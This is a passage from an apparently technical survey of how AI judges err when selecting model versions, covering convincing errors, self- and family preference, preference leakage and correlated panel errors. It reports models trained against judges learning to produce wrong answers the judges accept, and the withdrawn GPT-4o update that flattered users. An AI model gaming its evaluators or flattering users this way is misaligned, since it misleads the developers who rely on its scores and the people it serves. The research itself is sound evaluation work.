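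These experiments are closer to a checkpoint sweep than the training results are, because no model's weights change. But choosing a separate answer for each problem exploits a judge's mistakes more easily than choosing one model for all of them, because a single convincing error among 16 attempts can be enough to cause a wrong choice. In a sweep, one candidate supplies every answer, so convincing errors help it win only if it makes them more often than the others do. The 58.8-point gap therefore probably overstates what a sweep of 16 checkpoints would produce.

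### Why weak models on hard tasks are most exposed

The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy cannot be larger than the candidate's error rate. Let $a$ be the candidate's accuracy, $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $r$ the share of its correct answers that the judge rejects. Then

$$\text{pass rate}-a=(1-a)f-ar\le 1-a .$$

The gap reaches its maximum possible size when the judge accepts every answer, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. The experiments show how close the gap comes to that limit.

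| Qwen3 model and task, after training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning off | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning off | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning on | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

With reasoning off, the gap reached more than 90% of its limit. On TruthfulQA, the judge's pass rate was lower than the model's accuracy. A benchmark's difficulty matters only through the errors a particular model makes on it. For example, on hard competition-style math, Qwen3-4B with reasoning on was right 63.7% of the time, and the gap was 8.6 points before any training against the judge.

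The same arithmetic shows when convincing errors could reverse a choice. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer from two candidates, and 65% of the wrong answers from the more accurate one. If the candidates are 30% and 20% accurate, the less accurate one wins if the judge accepts more than about 69% of its wrong answers. If they are 90% and 80% accurate, the judge would have to accept more than 82.5%. The gap in accuracy is ten points in both cases, but the weaker pair makes many more errors, so its less accurate candidate can win with errors that are only slightly more convincing.

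The formula applies to answers that are either right or wrong. An essay or a piece of advice can be partly right, and much of its value may not depend on correctness, so no equally simple limit exists for the open-ended tasks where developers most need judges. Making a judge commit to its own answer first can reduce the error, but this also works only when the judge can solve the task.

### Two cases from developers

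OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update to GPT-4o after giving favourable metrics more weight than a warning about the model's behaviour. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

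Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations and a trial of the new version with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case shows how a flattering version can pass a selection process that does not measure flattery. It is not a clear example of an AI judge's bias, because the favourable signals included feedback from people and OpenAI's account does not mention AI judges among the evaluations. The users' response suggests that replacing an AI judge with quick human ratings might not remove a preference for flattery.

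The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model that judges its own answers during training. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its answers using several rubrics, or lists of criteria. Some rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some are meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward, and others, written by human annotators, cover particular kinds of instruction. The model can weigh most of these criteria against its own preferences.

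Moonshot also updates the judging model with results from tasks whose answers a program can check, aiming to make its more subjective verdicts reliable as well. This could help the judge notice errors that look plausible in mathematics or code, but such tasks give little direct evidence of when an essay should express doubt or when praise is deserved. Whether the reward favours confident answers depends largely on how the rubrics treat answers that express justified doubt.

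JudgeBiasBench independently measured the released model, Kimi K2 Instruct. Its rates of 9.0% for assertiveness and 11.9% for sycophancy are among the lower ones in the table. These rates describe its verdicts on other models' rewritten answers under a different prompt, so they don't show how confident or flattering its own answers became through training. The process also used verdicts to train the model, not to choose between finished versions.

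None of these studies measured confidence or flattery in checkpoints that an AI judge chose from a sweep. EMBER and JudgeBiasBench measured verdicts on edited answers, Zhou measured correctness, and OpenAI published no figures for how much more sycophantic the withdrawn version was than the one it replaced.

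## Do judges favour versions that resemble themselves?

Many judges favour answers from their own model family and from models trained on their text. This often raises those models' win rates by several points, but the effect varies widely between judges, and some current judges favour another company's models over their own.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than independent raters would. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines it as a judge scoring its own text higher than other text that human readers consider equally good. Family preference is the same tendency towards related models, such as older or smaller ones from the same developer. The judge is seldom a candidate in a sweep, so the relevant concerns there are family preference and any resemblance a candidate acquires by training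 on the judge's text.

### Separating preference from quality

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of independent judges. If $\delta$ is how much better the judge's own answer really is, $b$ is the extra credit the judge gives itself, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier for length control, then the measured bias is the average over prompts of

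$$\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta).$$

The same extra credit has more effect when the answers are close in quality. With $b$ = 0.4, the judge's own answer gains about 10 points of win probability if the two answers are equally good, but less than 4 points if it would have won 88% of the time without the credit.

For the unbiased verdict, the team combined the verdicts of three other language models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 answer pairs. The correction can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving its own answers a win rate of 52.3% when the three independent judges gave them 54.5%. A comparison with the Llama model's verdict alone, which was 50.0% for Qwen's answers, would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

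A weak judge can seem to favour itself when it is only unable to tell which answer is better. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct overrated its own answers by 41.7 points against the same Llama model, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but most of the 41.7 points could come from random judging. A model with half a billion parameters should lose nearly every comparison with one 140 times its size, and a judge that chose at random would have it win half of them.

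Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that judges also err on questions they answered wrongly themselves, regardless of who wrote the answer being judged, and that correcting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on answers of equal quality and found that stronger models often had larger self-preference.

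*Play Favorites* (2025) measured quality using expert ratings of nine models' answers to almost 600 prompts, and still found in its regression that judges favoured their own answers and those of related models. However, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that on tasks with checkable answers, some of judges' apparent bias towards their own answers is justified because those answers are better.

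### Family preference with the candidate held fixed

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model family's answers do better with a judge from that family than with other judges, which avoids the need for a true quality score. A judge from each of four open model families compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers.

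The last column below shows the more obvious measure, which is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the other three families. Support is a family's win rate against the other three.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference | Own family minus other families, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
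| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

When judges are compared on the same candidate, the Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families by exactly the same amount. A measure that ignores answer quality makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, because the whole panel rated Qwen's answers the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. Across all four families, the effect averages 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), and controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce it.

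These judges changed their verdicts with the order of the answers on 55.4% of pairs. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which also removed any family preference from them. On the remaining pairs, the average lift was 21.1 points. This suggests that the 6.7 points may be low for a judge that is rarely affected by order, but 21.1 is not a corrected estimate, because judges less affected by order contribute more of the remaining pairs.

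### Recognition, familiarity and shared training data

One proposed cause of self-preference is that a judge recognises its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to be better or worse at identifying their own text, and the models' self-preference rose or fell with that ability. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum describes this result as suggesting a causal link. For some models and datasets, swapping the labels that identified each text's author also reversed the preference. These results are good evidence that recognition can cause self-preference, but they are less helpful for a sweep, where the judge sees no labels and the candidates are other models.

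A judge may also favour text that it can easily predict, even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. Awuni and colleagues computed these probabilities for every answer. The typical token had a probability of about 50% under a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the answer and 25% under a judge from another family, which correspond to perplexities of 2 and 4.

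When they added this difference to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Predictability is closely tied to family preference, but the result does not show that predictability causes 61% of that preference. For example, related models may favour the same kinds of explanation, and so both write them and rate them highly. To test for causation, an experiment would have to vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality the same.

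Training data could produce both the familiarity and the shared taste. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same public conversations, and the models then overrated their own answers by only 2.1 and 1.1 points, respectively. The developers' own chat versions, trained on different data by different methods, overrated theirs by 6.1 and 7.6 points. Models also learn style from their training data. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same attractive style, the self-preference of the Llama-3.1-8B base model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

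### When resemblance can decide a sweep

If all the candidates resemble the judge to the same degree, self-preference affects them equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is probably close to true for a sweep over learning rates on a single dataset, although candidates that train for longer may imitate the data's author more closely.

To compare data sources, Kaur and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Base-v0.2 on 1,000 examples from each of two teacher models, which wrote the questions and answers. They also swapped the lists of skills that the teachers had drawn up. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on MT-Bench.

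| Teacher that wrote the examples | Model that listed the skills | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 38.5% | 7.33 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 7.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4-Turbo | 23.9% | 6.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.5% | 6.88 |

A team choosing between the teachers would keep GPT-4-Turbo's student, which leads by 13 points when each teacher works from its own skills. It is unclear from this comparison how much of that lead is bias. GPT-4-Turbo may have written better training examples, and Kaur and colleagues, who read them, thought Claude's were slightly less illustrative. MT-Bench gives the same ranking as AlpacaEval 2, but its judge also comes from OpenAI.

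The team checked for family bias by having Claude 3 Opus regrade three models taught by GPT-4-Turbo. Their length-controlled win rates rose by 7 to 14 points, and the team took this as evidence against inflated scores. But the opponent in every comparison was GPT-4-Turbo. If a GPT-4-Turbo judge favours its own answers over a student's imitation of them, switching to Claude would raise the student's score even if the original judge also favoured that student over one taught by Claude. None of the regraded models had learned from Claude, so the check did not test whether a GPT-4-Turbo judge favours its own students over Claude's.

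### Preference leakage

Settling that choice requires at least two teachers and two judges. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the resulting student models against each other. The team uses "preference leakage" to mean the extra credit a judge gives to a model trained on answers from that judge or a related model.

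In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2, each judge preferred the model it had taught. GPT-4o chose its own Mistral student on 55.1% of prompts, while Gemini chose that student on only 36.8% and its own on the other 63.2%. Both judges compared the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the 18-point difference between the judges.

The team's leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. The score in this example is 18.4%. When the students are closely matched, the score roughly equals the difference between the two judges in percentage points. If both judges are equally biased, each is off by about 9 points, and a student up to 9 points worse than its rival could win when its own teacher judges.

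The score can show that two judges disagree in the expected direction, but not which of them is biased. Measured against human comparisons of answers to 100 of the prompts, Gemini appeared to favour its student most and Llama least. Some pairs of judges showed little or no leakage. For GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the average score over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard was −0.1% or 1.7%, depending on the base model, compared with 23.6% and 27.9% for GPT-4o with Gemini.

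The team then varied the relation between the judge and the data source, using the GPT and Gemini students based on Mistral.

| Source of the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, reusing the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model of the judge's series, such as GPT-4o for a GPT-4-Turbo judge | 8.9% |
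| A model of the judge's family but a different series, such as GPT-4o for a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge | 2.8% |

The last figure may be low partly because weaker judges decide more often by chance or by position.

These results allow a rough guess at how much bias contributed to the 13-point lead in *Instruct-SkillMix*. The judge and the teacher there were two versions of GPT-4-Turbo released a few months apart, so they were more closely related than GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, the leakage score was 7.6% for models of the same series and 18.4% for the same model. Half of each is about 4 and 9 points, so bias might account for between a third and two thirds of the lead. The two studies used different students and teachers, so the true share could easily lie outside that range.

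Leakage also grew with the share of training answers that came from the judge. The team tested shares from 10% to 70%, with the rest written by humans or other models, and found no level below which the effect disappeared. In a sweep over data mixtures, the judge would therefore tend to favour the mixture with more of its own text. Leakage also depended on the training method. It averaged 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's answers and 5.2% when they learned by DPO from the teacher's verdicts, and was slightly negative when the teacher's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt.

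The judges favoured their students' answers even though they could not reliably recognise them. Their accuracy at identifying a related student's answers ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. The answers still carried traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Removing those traces reduced the bias. For the GPT and Gemini students, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the answers were rewritten to neutralise style, and to 9.8% when they were rewritten to neutralise formatting.

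This leakage overlaps with the style bias described earlier. If Gemini favours headings and its student has learned to use them, the higher scores it gives the student may reflect an ordinary preference for headings. The distinction matters little for the sweep, but controlling for formatting would also remove part of the leakage.

### Provider preference in current judges

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five newer judges against human voters on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025. For each provider, they took the comparisons that included exactly one of its systems and measured how much higher each judge scored that system than the voters did. The table gives the differences in points. The last column is the figure for the judge's own provider minus the average for the other four.

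| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own provider minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | +19.3 |

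Three of the five judges favour their own provider's systems by 13 to 19 points. Haiku marks Anthropic's systems down. Luna, an OpenAI model, favours Anthropic's systems far more than either of the larger Claude judges does. The 95% intervals exclude zero for every judge except Luna.

Part of the 13 to 19 points comes from preferences the judges share. All five rated the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than the voters did, which raises the last column for any judge. It helps to compare different judges' ratings of the same provider, as Awuni and colleagues did. Opus's +10.1 for Anthropic is only about 3 points above the average of the two judges from outside Anthropic, and Sonnet's +7.2 is about equal to that average. Flash-Lite's +15.5 for Google is about 11 points above the average of the other four judges, but only 3 above Haiku's rating. These comparisons depend heavily on Luna, which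 ran with its reasoning turned off and agreed least with the voters.

A gap between a judge and the voters could be the voters' error, since voters may reward attractive presentation that a careful judge discounts. The table is still the best available evidence on current judges, and it shows that a judge's provider is a poor guide to its preferences. Haiku's profile, for example, is much closer to that of Google's Flash-Lite than to those of the other two Claude models.

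Han and Kim also summarise an analysis that the Chatbot Arena team published on 30 September 2026. Twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from that year, and most favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. Some of these comparisons included an answer the judge had written, unlike those in Han and Kim's data.

### Whether to use a judge from another family

Li and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues both found that closer relatives of the judge usually received more extra credit, which supports the common advice to take a judge from a different family than the model under test. But every candidate in a sweep may be a Mistral model, and a judge from another family can still be closer to some candidates than to others, which is what matters when choosing between them. For the *Instruct-SkillMix* teachers, a judge related to neither OpenAI's model nor Anthropic's would have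 been better.

Family names are also an unreliable guide to how similar two models are. In the leakage experiments, training answers written by a Mistral model carried almost as much bias as answers written by the judge, because that Mistral model had learned from the judge. Developers often don't disclose which models wrote their training data, so a team may not know that a judge and a candidate were trained on the same model's output.

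A judge unrelated to the candidates can still strongly prefer one of them. A team comparing a Claude-taught model with a Gemini-taught one might reasonably pick GPT-6 Luna as the neutral judge. In Han and Kim's figures, however, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 points higher than human voters did, and Google's 11.4 points lower. A student only partly resembles its teacher, so the distortion would probably be smaller in the team's comparison, but it could still be larger than a related judge's. If all the candidates learned from the same data, the judge's family matters little, and the team can choose the most accurate judge.

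## Which biases survive averaging over prompts and judges?

A judge's preferences for formatting, for answers that express no doubt and for errors that look right survive averaging over prompts and largely survive averaging over judges. Averaging removes errors that vary from case to case, but not errors that consistently go in the same direction.

### What each kind of averaging removes

Suppose $k$ judges each compare candidate $c$ with the baseline on $n$ prompts, and the developers average all the verdicts. The error in the candidate's score has four parts:

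$$\text{error}_c=S_c+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}J_{jc}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}P_{ic}+\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}R_{ijc}.$$

$S_c$ is the reward that judges in general give for the candidate's style, and $J_{jc}$ is how far judge $j$ departs from that reward. $P_{ic}$ is how much prompt $i$ helps or hurts the candidate, whichever judge is used. $R_{ijc}$ is everything else, including chance in a single verdict. More prompts shrink the terms in $P$ and $R$, and more judges shrink those in $J$ and $R$, but neither changes $S_c$. With a single judge, $S_c+J_{jc}$ is the style reward $B_c$ from the example of 16 candidates.

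The table applies this to the biases described so far. The last column assumes that the same judge grades every benchmark.

| Source of error | More prompts | Both orders | Repeated verdicts | More judges | More benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the choice of prompts | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |
| Chance in single verdicts | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
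| Preference for a position, with a fixed order | Leaves | Removes most | Leaves | Reduces if judges favour different positions | Reduces if the direction changes with the task |
| Preference for length | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces, because judges differ | Mostly leaves |
| Preference for markdown | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces a little | Reduces if the subjects vary |
| Penalty for doubt, reward for flattery | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces a little | Mostly leaves |
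| Family preference | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces if the judges' families differ | Leaves |
| Acceptance of convincing errors | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces a little | Reduces on tasks the candidates find easy |

These entries combine the formula with separate studies of each bias, since no single experiment has compared them all.

Having the same judge repeat a verdict usually helps least. Han and Kim had each judge assess about 500 comparisons three times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times on every comparison, so repetition added nothing. GPT-6 Luna did so on 81% of them. Repetition could remove some of its chance variation, but would not change which systems it tends to prefer.

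### Accurate judges can misrank versions

Most tests of a judge measure how often it picks the better of two answers, regardless of which system wrote them. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, argue that such tests miss a judge's bias for or against particular systems. They averaged each judge's scores for many answers from each system, ranked the systems by those averages, and compared the result with a ranking based on human judgments. Across 48 judge set-ups, how well a judge did on single verdicts could differ from how well it ranked systems. Gao, Liu and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, report a similar difference.

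Two equally accurate judges can pick different winners because errors in opposite directions cancel when verdicts are averaged. Suppose two candidates have true win rates of 54% and 50%, and each judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong. If the first judge's errors are equally likely to flip a win or a loss, the candidates score 52.4% and 50%, and the better one still leads. If all of the second judge's errors on the weaker candidate turn losses into wins, that candidate scores 70% and wins easily.

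Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how bad this can get. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share $g$ of a model's answers, its errors can move that model's score by up to $1-g$ in either direction. They could raise one model's score by that much and lower another's, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than

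$$2(1-g).$$

That is 30 points for a judge with 85% agreement. The judge would need more than 99% agreement on each candidate to separate two that are 2 points apart.

The ranking can reverse completely when a judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge uses its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the key, and 80 of them are right. One candidate gets the same 80 right and 10 of the other 20, so its accuracy is 90%, and the judge also gives it 90%. A better candidate gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20, so its accuracy is 95%, but the judge gives it only 85% because the judge marks those 15 correct answers wrong. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on a multiple-choice benchmark using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, and the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

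The bound describes a worst case, and a judge that treats all candidates alike does much better. If it accepts the same share of every candidate's correct answers, and the same smaller share of every candidate's wrong ones, the pass rate rises with accuracy, so the judge ranks the candidates correctly even when all its scores are off. This no longer holds when one candidate's errors are more convincing than another's, as in Zhou's five training runs.

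*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that a judge's treating all candidates the same way is enough to recover their ranking when scores have two levels, but not when they have three or more. In an invented example, a judge scores answers from 0 to 2 but is too generous to adequate ones, giving bad, adequate and good answers averages of 0.2, 1.8 and 1.9. A candidate whose answers are half good and half bad has a true average of 1.0 and scores 1.05. One with 90% adequate and 10% bad answers has a true average of 0.9 but scores 1.64. Many rating scales for single answers have five or ten levels, so they can produce this kind of reversal.

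### Five judges on 4,000 human-voted comparisons

Han and Kim, whose figures on provider preferences appear in the previous section, designed their study mainly to test whether a ranking holds when the judge changes. They registered their hypotheses and froze their analysis code before collecting the verdicts. The 4,000 comparisons covered nine systems. Each judge saw every comparison in both orders, and they counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

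The researchers ranked the systems once from the human votes and once from each judge's verdicts. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. On 23 pairs, the human votes clearly favoured one system. The last column shows how many of these pairs also had a clear favourite in the judge's verdicts, and how often it was the system the humans favoured.

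| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in a different order, of 36 | Clear verdicts that matched the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

The researchers predicted a median tau above 0.8 but found 0.67. Every judge had low agreement with voters on single comparisons, yet Haiku and Flash-Lite ranked the systems almost as the voters did. These two judges' disagreements with individual votes must have largely cancelled out, so Dorner and colleagues' worst case is not the usual one.

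The majority vote was only two pairs behind the best single judges and did better than the other three. A team without human votes wouldn't know which of the five to trust.

More verdicts helped only with judges whose preferences already matched the voters'. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems in which voters chose one system at least 60% of the time, and checked how many comparisons each judge needed to favour the same system reliably. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 comparisons on 22 of the pairs. Even with up to 100, Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge either preferred the other system or was nearly indifferent. A larger sample might settle the near-indifferent cases, but it would only make a judge with the opposite preference look more certain.

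When no human labels are available, a common check is to repeat the evaluation with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. The judges' individual conclusions matched the human votes 80% of the time on average, while conclusions shared by two judges matched 90% of the time. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. When Luna was one of the two judges, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no shared conclusion. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't improve accuracy because both made the same single mistake. Comparing two judges can therefore expose a bad one, but they can still agree on a wrong conclusion.

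The study is small, with nine systems and one prompt, and the gain from replication depends on one judge that ran with its reasoning turned off. The researchers dropped a sixth judge after seeing the Anthropic judges' results, citing logistical reasons. With so few systems, the tau values alone could not distinguish systematic disagreement from random error, although the provider preferences are clear evidence of systematic disagreement.

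The human votes also record preference rather than correctness, and each comparison has only one vote. Han and Kim suggest that the larger Claude models may match voters less well because these models give more weight to correctness, but they can't test this with their data.

Checkpoints from one run are usually much closer in quality than these systems. In the *Instruct-SkillMix* run, the checkpoints from epoch 7 onward differed by less than 3 points on AlpacaEval 2, whereas the two systems in each pair in Han and Kim's test of sample size differed by at least 20 points in vote share. Han and Kim also cite a 2026 study by Brocai and Becker, which found that judges of text disagree mainly on pairs with small quality gaps. Such disagreement does little harm to a ranking of very different systems, but many sweeps consist largely of close pairs.

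### The effective number of judges

Adding judges helps less when they make mistakes on the same prompts. If $n$ judges each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $r$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

Independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges with the same noise as the panel:

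$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/r$. With $r$ = 0.39, no number of judges counts as more than about 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured $r$ for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, which is closer to a judge's work in a sweep.

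| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading commercial models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

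The three strongest judges came from different companies and were right on 92% of pairs on average, but they shared so many of their errors that they counted as fewer than one and a half independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found the same problem in a much larger panel, where 32 judges counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 by a similar measure on three language-inference tasks.

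These correlations matter when a team calculates error margins. Ten judges on 100 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts, but treating them as 1,000 independent observations makes a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues found that this mistake turned an insignificant difference into a significant one in 28% of samples on one category of prompts, but in at most 2% on mathematics.

For a sweep, the effective number is only an indirect guide to bias, because it depends on whether judges err on the same prompts, not whether they favour the same candidate. Suppose two judges each give undeserved wins to markdown on a random tenth of the prompts, chosen independently. Their errors are uncorrelated, but both judges favour the candidate with the most markdown. Judges may also all err on the same ambiguous prompts without favouring any candidate, and that error shrinks as the team adds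 prompts. With hundreds of prompts, the judges' shared preferences matter more than whether they err on the same prompts.

### Errors that all the judges share

Zhou argues that no way of counting approvals can protect a panel from an error all its judges make. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Whether the panel requires a majority, a weighted majority or unanimity, an extra approval can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. So if a wrong answer looks plausible enough that every judge is almost certain to approve it, the panel is almost certain to accept it. Adding judges of the same kind doesn't help, because they respond to the same plausibility.

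A panel could avoid this only if at least one judge rejected such answers for other reasons. The proof also assumes that the judges decide independently once an answer's plausibility is fixed. Zhou points out that this assumption favours the panel, since any further tendency to agree would make a panel that requires unanimity accept more wrong answers.

Zhou tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the arithmetic problems described earlier. The panel accepted an answer only if every model did. After the answering model had trained on a judge's verdicts, the panel still accepted 55% of its wrong answers. If the panel's models had decided independently, it would have accepted about 47%. The 55% comes from the least affected of three training runs, and the average was 65%.

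Because of that training, those figures are only indirect evidence about sweeps, and the results without it are more relevant. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong arithmetic answers, compared with the 24% expected if its three judges erred independently. On programming problems, a panel of two Qwen models and a Gemma model unanimously accepted 16% of the programs that failed their tests, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent judges. Requiring unanimity still helped somewhat there, since the judges individually accepted between 26% and 60% of the faulty programs. But a strict rule also rejects correct answers, and on the arithmetic problems the panel was no better than its Qwen member alone at separating right answers from wrong ones.

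A majority vote on each prompt can strengthen a shared preference for style. In Soumik's test, if there were no ties, the five judges would pick markdown over plain prose with the same content between 55% and 88% of the time. If they decided independently, a majority would pick markdown 92% of the time, more often than any one judge. Averaging the five verdicts would instead give the markdown answer 77% of the credit. The majority would favor markdown less often if the judges' decisions were correlated, but a team worried about a shared preference still has reason to average verdicts rather than take a majority vote.

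Han and Kim's judges also often disagreed with the human votes on the same comparisons. When all three cheaper judges picked a winner, all three went against the voter 15.8% of the time. Independent disagreements would have produced a rate of 3.5%. This is weaker evidence of a shared error than it looks, because every competent judge will disagree with a voter's odd choice.

### Where a varied panel helps

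The main case for panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). It found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge across six datasets. The panel also showed less bias towards related models and cost less than a seventh as much.

In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. It scored 84.2% against the panel's 77.7% on one dataset, 91.2% against 88.7% on another, and almost the same on the third. Kohli's explanation is that Verga and colleagues compared the panel with an average judge, not the best one. A panel protects a team that might otherwise pick a bad judge, as Han and Kim's majority did. A team that can identify the best judge from human labels has less to gain from a panel.

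Combining judges can help even when their effective number is low. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models checked product descriptions with three prompts each. The 21 combinations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but their majority vote was at least as accurate as any one of them. The test favoured the majority, because experts reviewed few of the labels that the majority had confirmed. Three model families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, while one family with three prompts reached 89.9%, so varying the model seems to add more than rewording the instructions.

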